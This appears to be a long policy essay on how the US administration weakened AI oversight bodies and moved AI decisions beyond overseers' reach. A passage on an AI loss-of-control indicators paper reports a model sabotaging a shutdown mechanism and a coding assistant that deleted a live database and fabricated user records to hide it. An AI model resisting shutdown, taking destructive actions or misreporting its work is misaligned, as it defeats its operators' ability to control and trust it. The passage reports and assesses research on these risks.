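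Other models in the survey suggest further ways to misread a leader's move. In one by Grillo and Prato, a moderate leader attacks a democratic norm and then backs down, because voters who feared the worst are relieved and reward the retreat, so a leader might set off a false alarm on purpose. In another by Howell, Shepsle and Wolton, a legislature or court lets a leader take on new authority because the leader may need it in an emergency. Each extension becomes the starting point for the next, so the leader's power can keep growing even though nobody is hiding anything.

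People who raise the alarm can have mixed motives too. In Miller's model, opposition politicians gain office if the public rises up against the leader, so they are tempted to raise false alarms. If voters are very ready to mobilize, the opposition calls on them too often, and the leader responds by grabbing power more often. Jelnov and Senkov (2026), in *Democratic backsliding in times of crisis*, apply a similar idea to emergency powers. Benevolent and dictatorial leaders may both impose restrictions, and the opposition knows whether the emergency is real while citizens don't. If the opposition protests only when it has good reason, a protest exposes a dictatorial leader and citizens join it. If some opponents might protest against every restriction, citizens who think dictators are rare ignore the protests, and a dictatorial leader can grab power. But when dictators are fairly likely, citizens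 join any protest, and opponents who always protest can deter a power grab.

These models show what can happen under stated assumptions, not how often it does. They all imply that a single early move, or a single protest against it, is usually weak evidence about a leader's intentions.

### Listing the signs in advance

When an event is ambiguous, people's loyalties can strongly shape how they judge it. In a Polish survey experiment, *Are Citizens Vigilant of Changing the Balance of Power*, supporters of both the government and the opposition saw a proposed reform of checks and balances as well meant when their own party was behind it and as malicious when it came from the other side. One remedy is for observers to decide which actions would worry them before they know who will take them.

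During the Cold War, intelligence analysts developed a method called indications and warning for spotting early-warning signs. They listed the steps a hostile state would have to take before it attacked, such as moving fuel and ammunition forward. Each step on the list is an indicator, and evidence that someone has taken it is an indication.

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, applies the method to a different danger, that people will lose control of AI systems. Indicators are events to watch for, and indications are events already being observed. The paper lists seven indicators, including deception and attempts to avoid shutdown, and logs documented cases under them. For example, it lists OpenAI's o3 model sabotaging a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials as self-preserving behavior. It also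 proposes warning levels from 0 to 5. Level 1 means that people have seen the behavior only in research settings, while level 5 means that controls have failed and nobody can repair them. The paper does not assign a current level.

The separation between list and log is worth copying, but the paper also shows how hard it is to keep. Its indicators came partly from trends that were already visible, and the logged cases predate the list, so the log can't test whether the indicators predict anything. The log also counts some cases several times. A coding assistant that deleted a live database and invented more than 4,000 user records to cover it up appears under deception, self-preservation and scheming. The scheme treats three or more indicators in a single case as a mark of level 4. By the same reasoning as for the budget cut and the hiring freeze, though, three labels on one incident aren't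 three independent signs.

A list of early-warning signs for AI oversight would need entries that a leader's supporters and critics could check in the same way. "The president's office receives a testing agency's findings before the public does" meets this standard because a reporter or a legislator can confirm it and date it, while "The president is hostile to oversight" does not. The White House's reported request for informal updates from CAISSI would come close to matching the first entry. But if that request is the reason for adding the entry, it is not evidence of the entry's precision. Measuring precision would require recording how often later requests of the same kind were not followed by weaker oversight.

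Lists of political warning signs will probably always be less reliable than lists of military ones. An army can't invade without supplies, but a leader has many ways to weaken an overseer and may need none of the steps on the list. The CIA's declassified memo *Indication and Warning* also cites the political scientist Richard Betts's point that nobody can list the signs of an event that nobody has imagined. But waiting for certainty is no safer. In *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, Copple (2024) uses Pearl Harbor and the 1973 Yom Kippur War to argue that dividing warnings into ambiguous and unambiguous ones gives policymakers a false sense of security. Graded warning levels can help, because people can agree in advance to ask questions at a low level and save drastic measures for a high one.

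## Dismissing overseers and cutting off their staff, money and information

A leader can leave an overseer and its legal duties in place but disable it by taking away the people, money or information it needs. Five signs of this are easy to confirm and date: a dismissal without a stated cause, a post that stays empty or goes to an acting head, a deep cut to staff or budget, a halt to published reports, and a change that makes the overseer report to the leader's office.

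All five can have innocent explanations. Directors resign for better jobs, governments need to save money, and some test results would help attackers. The reasons officials gave at the time and what they did next are therefore part of the evidence.

### CAISSI

In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct CAISI, but Burns lasted only four days. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported the department's account on April 23. It said the department had selected Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, while Burns was still going through the hiring process, and an official thanked Burns for being willing to serve. MeriTalk relays a different account from The Washington Post, which reported that the White House forced Burns to resign after realizing that Burns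 had worked for Anthropic.

Neither account mentions poor performance, which nobody could have judged in four days. A possible conflict of interest would have been a respectable reason, since a former Anthropic employee would have been in charge of testing Anthropic's models, but the department knew about it when it made the appointment.

On May 5 the department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would hand over new models for security testing before releasing them. A week later, Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the department had removed the announcement from its website and that nobody had explained why. In June, unnamed people told the Wall Street Journal that White House officials had ordered the removal until an executive order on AI testing was ready. The story also appeared in Hindustan Times as *White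 House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

In the most serious step, according to the same story, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told the center to stop publishing its assessments of AI models while the government carried out the new order, which set up a voluntary review of advanced models under the Treasury and security agencies. The Journal's sources gave no other reason, and this one suggested a temporary halt. A security argument is also plausible, because models such as Anthropic's Mythos could carry out cyberattacks, and a public report on how well a model breaks into networks might help an attacker choose one. But some officials saw a struggle over who controls the testing and were upset that a new group would do work the center already did. A White House spokeswoman replied that the whole administration was working closely together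 and that Cairncross was doing excellent work. CAISI's internal testing continued.

The halt was only partial. On July 17 the center published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that CAISI (2026) judged to be probably the most capable open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) at its release. Six days later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, another Chinese model, had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. The security argument evidently didn't prevent the publication of detailed findings about cyberattacks. It may still have applied to unreleased American models, whose abilities outsiders can't check. Anyone can download and test GLM-5.2, so withholding findings about it would protect little.

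Even the center's assessments of Chinese models had narrowed. The administration's 2025 AI Action Plan told the center to examine these models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results as appropriate. On August 13 Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that the center had reportedly dropped this subject from its latest reports. The published key findings on GLM-5.2 fit that complaint, since they cover the model's abilities and security but not censorship. An observer who only counted reports would have noticed nothing wrong in July, because seeing the change required a list of the subjects the center normally covered.

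Fall had resigned by then, after three months in the job. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on July 20 that the department had always intended the appointment to be temporary and expected to name a new director in the coming weeks. If the appointment was always meant to be temporary, the department replaced Burns in April with a stopgap. In early December, the center still had only an acting director. Khanna's letter describes both Burns and Fall as "ousted", but the evidence for this is good for Burns and much weaker for Fall. Khanna gave Lutnick until September 1 to justify both departures, the deleted web page and the blocked reports.

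FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the center received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years. A $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years, brings this year's total to about $15 million, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The loan probably explains why Transformer puts the British institute's funding at almost six times the center's, while the Associated Press puts it at about eight times. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, thinks the center will eventually need close to $100 million a year. The House science committee unanimously approved his bill to give the center a permanent legal basis and $20 million a year, and House rules kept the committee from going higher.

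A funding cut is the only one of the five signs that did not appear at CAISSI, though a flat budget still buys less testing each year as models become more numerous and capable. Congress has more direct control over funding than over the other four, and both parties there wanted to spend more.

### Would being closer to the White House help?

In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site, that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official spoke of coordination problems. The informal reporting arrangement that the Associated Press described in November looks like a looser version of the same plan.

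The argument for the move is that the center had little influence where it was, and that its testers might be heard if they worked near the president's advisers. In June the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from the public. CAISI seems to have run tests days earlier, but Transformer found that the results had little effect on the decision, which was made by advisers, cabinet members and business leaders close to the president. Transformer concluded that the center was not under threat but had been "sidelined".

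The center might also get more money. Kratsios, who would be one of the two people supervising its staff, told a House hearing in July that it "can certainly benefit from more resources". Britain's example is also somewhat encouraging, because the chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and the institute does not seem to have suffered for it. The safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that CAISSI found.

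The trouble is that the American supervisors would include Cairncross, who reportedly told the center to stop publishing. His office also turned down a request for key documents about the administration's voluntary AI testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, even though the government had reached an agreement in September with Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them. In Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal advocacy group, argues that the administration is treating model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy and executive discretion. Under that approach, risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights get less attention.

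Both sides could be right, because they are talking about different leaders. A center with the president's backing may be a better check on AI companies releasing dangerous models than an obscure one without it, but the move weakens a check on how the president uses power over those companies. Anthropic was feuding with the White House when the government restricted its models. Published test results would have helped outsiders judge whether the restriction was based on evidence of danger, but a center whose senior staff work for the White House is in a poor position to publish results that embarrass the White House.

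### The Pentagon's test office

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, an office Congress created in 1983, checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions before the Pentagon buys them in large numbers. Congress gave it responsibility for live-fire testing in 1986, after Army officials allegedly misled lawmakers about how the Bradley Fighting Vehicle had performed. In annual reports, the office tells Congress which weapons have serious problems.

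AI makes this kind of test more important. A targeting system may recognize tanks almost perfectly in the images its manufacturer collected, then fail in smoke or when an opponent puts out cheap decoys. The manufacturer's own tests may never reveal this. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons therefore gives the office a role in overseeing realistic tests of them. In December 2024, the Pentagon published the office's guidance on testing AI-enabled systems as a manual.

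In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to the office. Military Times reports that its staff fell by about 74 percent and its budget by nearly 80 percent. Hegseth said an internal review had found that some of its functions duplicated other work or were not required by law, and that removing them would save money and get weapons to troops faster. The planned savings of about $300 million equal 0.02 percent of the $1.5 trillion budget the Pentagon later proposed for 2027. Savings that small don't show that saving money was the main motive, although a department might still cut an office it considers wasteful.

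The federal civilian workforce as a whole shrank by roughly a tenth in 2025. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which mainly helps defend power grids and other essential systems against hackers, lost nearly a third of its staff, according to *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026). Weakening that agency seems unlikely to free a president from scrutiny, so cuts on that scale are weak evidence of a leader's attitude to oversight. A cut of three-quarters goes far beyond the general trend, and the one at the test office came from an order aimed at that office alone.

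The second step was to require a Defense Department access card to read the office's annual reports, including some that had been public for years. The law requires the office to publish these reports. A defense official said that foreign adversaries could use AI tools to compile detailed profiles of US military weaknesses. This concern is reasonable for new reports, because AI makes it much easier to combine scattered facts, but less convincing for old ones, which any interested government has had years to copy.

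Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, asked Hegseth for an explanation by August 26, 2026. The removal therefore came at most 15 months after the cuts. That was a long lead time, and congressional staff or a university library could have copied the entire public archive in an afternoon in June 2025. By the reasoning in the auditor's budget example, copying it would have been worthwhile even if the chance of losing the reports had been one in twenty.

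Copying the archive would not have replaced the missing testers, however. In June 2026 GAO warned that the Pentagon's push to field new weapons would outpace the office's ability to catch problems before they reach troops. The same month, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), Trump told the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its main policy on autonomous weapons. The office has fewer people to test AI weapons while the Pentagon is under orders to adopt more AI.

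### Inspectors general

A president may dismiss an inspector general for almost any reason but must tell Congress what it is. The law has required 30 days' notice since 2008, and since 2022 the notice has had to include a detailed, case-specific explanation.

On January 24, 2025, four days after Trump returned to office, the White House fired about 17 inspectors general by email, effective immediately, citing "changing priorities". They included the inspectors general of the departments of Defense, State and Veterans Affairs. Congress did not receive the advance notice or the detailed reasons that the law requires. Trump told reporters that the firings were a very common thing to do.

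The only earlier president to do anything similar was Ronald Reagan, who dismissed every sitting inspector general in January 1981. A spokesman promised replacements "meaner than a junkyard dog". Members of both parties protested, and Reagan rehired several of the inspectors and filled the other posts. In 1988 he signed a law that gave inspectors general to many more agencies. The 1981 dismissals were a false alarm, because no lasting damage followed. George H. W. Bush asked for the inspectors' resignations in 1989 but backed down. After that, new presidents generally kept the inspectors they inherited.

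Other presidents dismissed individual inspectors general. In 2009 Barack Obama removed Gerald Walpin, the inspector general for the agency that runs AmeriCorps. He at first told Congress only that he no longer had full confidence in Walpin, and the White House gave more specific reasons after senators complained. In the spring of 2020 Trump dismissed the inspector general for the intelligence agencies, Michael Atkinson, who had passed on the complaint that led to Trump's first impeachment. Atkinson's dismissal is more worrying because he had recently done something that harmed the president. Walpin's may also have been retaliation, since he had clashed with a political ally of Obama.

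The timing of a dismissal and the choice of replacement can both be warning signs. On February 10, 2025, the inspector general of the US Agency for International Development reported that staff cuts and a funding freeze had badly weakened oversight of $8.2 billion in aid. The White House dismissed the inspector general, Paul Martin, the next day. That summer, the Senate confirmed an adviser to the secretary of veterans affairs as that department's new inspector general. Federal law requires inspectors general to be chosen without regard to politics, but it does not bar someone who has just worked for the official they will audit.

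The White House budget office then withheld funds, starting October 1, 2025, from the council that serves all the inspectors general. Many of their websites went offline, including a shared site where the public could read reports and find out how to report fraud. The budget office said that inspectors general had become corrupt and partisan. It released some of the money after senators from both parties objected. By the end of the year, more than half of the presidentially appointed inspector general posts were vacant. Advocacy groups see these actions as a single campaign, and Public Citizen's *Undoing Accountability* calls them "attacks" on inspectors general in its subtitle.

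The administration can argue that inspectors general work in the executive branch, and that a president who answers to voters for waste and fraud can reasonably want inspectors who share the government's priorities. Reagan made much the same argument. It supports replacing inspectors quickly, but it is hard to reconcile with leaving their posts empty.

Inspectors general are among the few officials who can examine a department's own use of AI. In January 2025 the Homeland Security inspector general, one of those Trump kept, reported that the department had begun to govern its AI but needed to do more to make sure it used the technology appropriately. The office could reach this finding because it had the right to see internal records. When the post is empty, the department still has audit staff, but they work for an acting head who may want the permanent job and knows that the last person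 to hold it was dismissed.

### The privacy oversight board

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews counterterrorism programs, many of them secret, for their effect on Americans' rights. It has five members, no more than three from one party, and needs three for a quorum. In January 2025 the White House asked the three Democratic members to resign and dismissed them when they didn't. That left one Republican, who could not approve a board report or open a new investigation alone, so the dismissals stopped most of the board's work.

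The law that governs the board does not explicitly protect its members from dismissal, and the Supreme Court's reasoning in *Slaughter* makes such protection harder to defend. Still, Congress reserved seats for the minority party so that the board's findings would be credible to both parties. The year before the dismissals, the board held a public forum on AI in counterterrorism, where agencies use software to sort through more messages than analysts could read.

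The board's history also bears on the argument about CAISSI. The board was part of the White House when it started work in 2006. In 2007 one member, Lanny Davis, a Democrat, resigned in protest after the White House made more than 200 changes to the board's first report to Congress. Later that year Congress made the board an independent agency outside the White House. This is one case, with a different president and a different subject, but it shows that an overseer's report can be altered when the overseer is part of the office it checks.

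The board's formal independence did not help immediately. The old members' terms ended in January 2008, and the new board had no members until 2012, under George W. Bush and then Barack Obama. It lacked a quorum again for much of 2017 and 2018. Presidents of both parties have left the board unable to act, without dismissing anybody. Empty seats on this board are common, so a vacancy alone is a weak sign, but no president had dismissed every member from the other party before.

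### Career staff

Dismissals at the top affect a few dozen people, but a final rule issued in February 2026 took away most rights to appeal a dismissal from a much larger group, career officials whose jobs influence policy. The US government's personnel office, which issued the rule, estimated that it would cover about 50,000 posts, or 2 percent of the federal workforce. Trump first ordered a separate category for these officials, called Schedule F, in October 2020, but President Biden revoked the order in January 2021 before it had much effect. Trump revived the idea on returning to office, under the name Schedule Policy/Career.

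The administration argues that managers find it nearly impossible to remove officials who do bad work or obstruct an elected government's policies. The rule forbids dismissing people for their political views and keeps merit-based hiring. Critics reply that an official who can't appeal has no practical way to enforce that ban.

The effect on AI oversight depends largely on which posts the government includes. An engineer who runs tests at CAISI does not obviously make policy, but the person who decides which results to publish, or who drafts the standard that a model has to meet, arguably does. If the government moves such posts into the new category, a tester who reports an unwelcome result risks the same treatment as the inspectors general. Dismissing one or two people would be enough to make the rest careful about what they write. This effect would be hard to observe because the reports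 would keep coming out. The list of reclassified posts is a better warning sign, since people can check it before anyone is dismissed.

### Which step came first

The first publicly known step was different at the Pentagon's test office than at the other three overseers:

| Overseer | First known step | Later step | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | Director removed, April 2026 | Halt to public assessments, June 2026 | About 2 months |
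| Pentagon test office | Staff and budget cut, May 2025 | Public reports taken offline, by August 2026 | At most 15 months |
| Inspectors general | About 17 dismissed, January 2025 | Shared funds withheld and websites dark, October 2025 | About 8 months |
| Privacy board | Three members dismissed, January 2025 | Loss of quorum | None |

At CAISSI, the test office and the inspectors general, the public lost access to information after the overseer had lost people. One likely reason is that an acting head or a much smaller staff is less likely than an established director or inspector to object, perhaps publicly, to withholding reports. The Pentagon fits this pattern better than the table suggests. Its inspector general, the person best placed to investigate the cuts to the test office, was among those dismissed in January 2025, four months before the cuts.

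All four cases come from one administration and a period of less than two years, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. In each of them, further weakening of oversight followed the first steps. The dismissals of 1981 and the years when the board sat empty show that the same first steps can also lead to recovery, or to nothing worse than neglect.

The order in which the public learns of events can also be misleading. The Information reported in October that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage CAISSI six months earlier, which would be mid-April, around the time Burns lost the job. The dates are too rough to show which happened first, but White House involvement in running the center, which looked from outside like the last step, may have been the first. Members of Congress could have learned of it in the spring by asking the Commerce Department who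 was supervising the center.

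## Moving AI decisions out of overseers' reach

A leader can also weaken oversight without touching an overseer's staff, budget or legal powers, by making important decisions where the overseer can't see or change them. Leaders do this by keeping decisions secret, overriding other lawmakers, punishing suppliers that set limits, or using emergency powers and disregarding court orders. Going around an overseer is harder to notice than dismissing one, because the overseer looks as strong as before. It is also harder to distinguish from ordinary government, since every administration keeps secrets, sues states and drops suppliers.

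### A classified test for new AI models

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a government review of the most advanced AI models before companies release them. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes four parts:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models.
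2. A model above a certain threshold counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes this determination after consulting other officials.
3. Developers can choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
4. Developers and officials together select the trusted partners that get early access.

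The wording leaves it unclear whether the NSA director sets the threshold, decides which models cross it, or does both.

The order doesn't require anyone to report to Congress, and it gives GAO no role. Hickok (2026) pointed out both omissions in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, two weeks after the signing. Executive orders often leave out such duties, and this one doesn't stop a committee from demanding a briefing or GAO from starting an audit, but they would have to know what to ask for. The order also doesn't mention the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, since renamed CAISSI), and it gives the deciding role to an intelligence agency that does most of its work in secret.

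Officials had a good reason to classify the benchmark. Hickok accepts that publishing it would help adversaries work out which attacks the government can detect. The agreements that gave NIST access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models before the order did not provide for public results either, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

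The administration then kept the rules for the review secret, although the order had not classified them. Officials finished these rules, which they call the voluntary framework, at the start of August. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that policymakers had expected to see them. A White House official replied that the lack of classification didn't mean the administration would "broadcast them to everyone." Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported that companies saw the final document at a meeting but could not scan or photograph it.

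Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents, but the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), which summarizes the government's October 30 letter. The government withheld the seven-page framework partly under the exemption for national security secrets, although the official's remark in August implied that the framework was unclassified. Officials may have classified it after that remark, or only part of it may be secret. A judge could settle this by reading the document in private. Another 28 records are messages, nearly all emails, telling AI companies which trusted partners could get early access to a covered model. The first is dated June 25, so officials were approving partners five weeks before they finished the rules.

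The order expressly rules out a mandatory license, but the review may be less voluntary in practice. De Mooy (2026) notes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that while officials were writing the framework, export controls shut down Anthropic's newest models for 19 days. A company that has watched this happen to a competitor has a strong reason to volunteer for review. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Semafor that the administration was building a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors. A formal license would probably need an act of Congress, and a company that was refused one could sue.

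The Semafor column *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* defends the secrecy, arguing that there is little to hide because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe, and that the review mainly gives the government a head start on new cyber capabilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. De Mooy agrees that reviewing models before release is reasonable. But for decades, export-control thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, have been public while the government's assessment methods stayed classified. The same division would work for AI reviews, because an adversary would learn little about the test from knowing which law the government relies on or how long a review takes.

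A classified test is therefore a weak warning sign, because a government that wasn't trying to avoid scrutiny would probably classify it too. The refusal to publish the rest of the rules is a stronger sign. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that in early August five Democratic senators asked the administration for an unclassified explanation of its policy, with a classified annex if necessary. That would have told Congress how the review worked while protecting the secrets. Gold's *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (2026) reports that two senators were still asking about the unreleased framework in October.

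### Overriding state lawmakers

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to pass a ten-year ban on states enforcing their own AI laws. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill. On December 11 Trump pursued much the same aim without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365.

A president can't repeal a state law. Federal law usually overrides state law through a statute, or through rules that an agency makes under one. The order, published in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), therefore works indirectly:

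- The attorney general sets up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department publishes a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days.
- States on the list lose access to part of a federal broadband fund. Other agencies consider giving grants only to states that agree not to enforce such laws.
- The FTC and the Federal Communications Commission consider federal standards that would override state ones.

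The Commerce Department's list must include laws that may unconstitutionally force AI companies to disclose or report information. This part of the list is the most relevant to oversight, because regulators and the public often learn about a company's safety problems only when a law requires the company to report them.

The order's stated reasons are that 50 sets of rules are hard to comply with, especially for start-ups, that some states force companies to build ideological bias into their models, and that some state laws regulate business beyond the state's borders. Congress could reasonably adopt a single national standard for the first reason alone. The order asks the president's advisers to draft one that leaves in place state laws on child safety and on the states' own use of AI.

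Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, objects that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws. According to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), the Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over Colorado's AI Act. In May, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the act with a narrower law that EPIC says removes "many important safety and testing requirements." The lawsuits may have hastened the change, but they were not the only cause. Governor Jared Polis already had reservations when he signed the original act in 2024, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026).

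On July 1, two days after the Supreme Court ruled in *Slaughter*, the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a statement that federal law overrides state laws like Colorado's where they conflict. The two Democratic commissioners Trump had dismissed could have voted on it and published a dissent, though they might not have stopped it because a full commission would have had a Republican majority.

The order has so far mostly failed to stop state laws. By the end of November 2026, no court had upheld the administration's theory and Congress had passed no statute. States have kept legislating, and in June ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that they were regulating AI more and more, six months after Trump's warning.

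Congress may do more than the order did. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan proposed letting states keep any law more protective than the federal one. Without that change, the effect on oversight would depend on who enforces the federal duties. After *Slaughter*, the president could probably dismiss the members of a federal commission at will, but cannot dismiss a state attorney general. Twenty-six attorneys general from both parties asked Congress in September to protect their power to enforce AI laws, according to Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026).

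### Punishing a supplier

Companies that supply AI to the government can also limit how it uses the technology. Anthropic has no duty to check the government, so it is not an overseer in the sense used here. But its terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon could not change those terms by itself.

The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for "all lawful purposes." In January 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered similar language into the department's AI contracts, and on February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to agree. Anthropic refused. On February 27 Trump told federal agencies on social media to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Congress created this label mainly for suppliers that an adversary might use for sabotage or spying,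 and the label keeps them out of defense contracts. No American company had publicly received it before, according to CGTN (2026).

The Pentagon used two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9, as the law firm A&O Shearman explains. One formal determination, dated March 3, reached the company only on March 19, ten days after it sued, according to a court brief by Anthropic (2026).

The two courts have so far come out differently:

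- On March 26 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked one designation and the two social media directives. She found evidence that the department was punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in the press, which she called "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", as NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports. The government appealed.
- On April 8 a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., declined to pause the other designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war, according to MeriTalk. The panel did not decide whether the designation was lawful. At a hearing in May the judges seemed skeptical of Anthropic's case, as the headline of Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk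 Label* (2026) indicates.
- In late August a judge ruled against the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal and that the case in Washington was still open.

The government's main argument, made by Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche, is that authority over the military belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company." This is a strong argument because nobody elected Anthropic's chief executive, and a company that can veto military operations also has power that few people can hold to account.

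Anthropic's lawyer replied in court that if Claude doesn't meet the government's needs, the government can choose not to buy it. That would have left the company free to sell to everyone else, but the designation stopped defense contractors from using its models on their Pentagon work. Anthropic also argued that the principle affects every contractor whose views the government dislikes.

A limit to "lawful purposes" also depends on what the law forbids, and no federal statute specifically bans fully autonomous weapons. The main restrictions are in a Pentagon directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite. Under either side's position, no independent overseer would be in charge of these uses. Congress could provide that oversight by writing the limits into law, which would bind both the Pentagon and its suppliers.

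The dispute is a useful warning sign mainly because of its likely effect on other suppliers. They can now see what may happen to a supplier that refuses publicly, and most of them will negotiate in private, where no overseer can watch.

### Emergency powers

Emergency laws give a leader extra authority once the leader decides it is necessary, and the legislature usually has to act to take that authority back. The Defense Production Act of 1950, a Korean War law, similarly lets a president direct private industry after finding that national defense requires it.

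President Biden used the act in October 2023 to make developers of the most powerful AI models report their safety test results to the government. His administration argued that such models could pose serious national security risks. Republican lawmakers and industry groups objected that Congress had written the act to secure supplies, not to regulate software. Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025. In February 2026 Hegseth threatened to use the same act to make Anthropic supply Claude on the Pentagon's terms, but the Pentagon chose the supply-chain designation instead.

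Biden's order strengthened oversight of AI companies in one sense, by giving the government more information about them. But Biden stretched a defense law to do this instead of asking Congress for a new one. People who approved of that had less ground to object when another administration proposed a very different use of the law.

### Disregarding court orders

A court can check a leader only if the leader obeys its rulings. This applies to the lawsuits over the testing framework, state AI laws and Anthropic, though none of the available counts of non-compliance is specifically about AI.

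NationofChange's *Trump administration defies one in three court orders, undermining rule of law* (2025) summarizes an early count of the Trump administration's defiance of court orders, which The Washington Post published in July 2025. The Journal's *Takeaways from AP report on Trump administration's defiance of lower court orders* describes the Associated Press's 2026 review of court records. Just Security, a law and policy site, keeps a running list of cases in *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation* (2025). Patrick Schiltz, the chief federal judge in Minnesota, compiled another list for the court.

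| Count | Period | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Post | January to July 2025 | Lawsuits with rulings against the administration in which officials faced accusations of defiance | 57 of 165 |
| Associated Press | 15 months from January 2025 | Lawsuits in which a district judge found a violation | At least 31 |
| Just Security | Year to January 19, 2026 | Cases of non-compliance, without the recent wave of immigration detention cases | 32 |
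| Just Security | Up to June 2026 | Immigration detention cases with non-compliance | At least 740 |
| Judge Schiltz | January 2026 | Violated orders in Minnesota immigration detention cases | 96, in 74 cases |

The Post's figure is the highest as a share, but it is a count of accusations. AlterNet's *'Shocking': New report reveals scope of Trump's 'intentional noncompliance' with courts* quotes the Post's wording, "accused of defying court orders" in roughly a third of the lawsuits. NationofChange's headline turned this into defiance of one in three orders, which is wrong because the Post counted lawsuits, not orders, and many of the accusations were unproven.

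The Associated Press counted only lawsuits in which a judge had found that the administration failed to comply with a ruling. It counted 31, about one in eight of the lawsuits in which courts had at least temporarily blocked the administration's actions, according to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Trump flouts lower court rulings in unprecedented display of executive power*. Just Security found almost the same number over a slightly shorter period. One in eight is the best available estimate of the rate for lawsuits about government policy.

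The White House says it complies with "lawful" rulings. Fortune (2026) reports that its spokeswoman pointed out that higher courts had overturned some of the district judges, and that higher courts sided with the White House in nearly half of the 31 lawsuits. That weakens the case that the judges were right about the law, but it doesn't excuse disobedience. Someone who thinks a court order is wrong normally has to obey it until a higher court suspends it, whereas an administration that complies only with the rulings it considers lawful is deciding for itself which orders to obey.

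The immigration figures are weaker evidence of intent, because missed deadlines and outright refusals can both count as violations. Still, the Justice Department itself told a New Jersey judge that officials had violated more than 50 orders there since December 2025, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. Pompilio's *Tracking Government Non-Compliance in Habeas Corpus Cases* counts each case once, even if officials violated several orders in it, so its total understates the number of violations.

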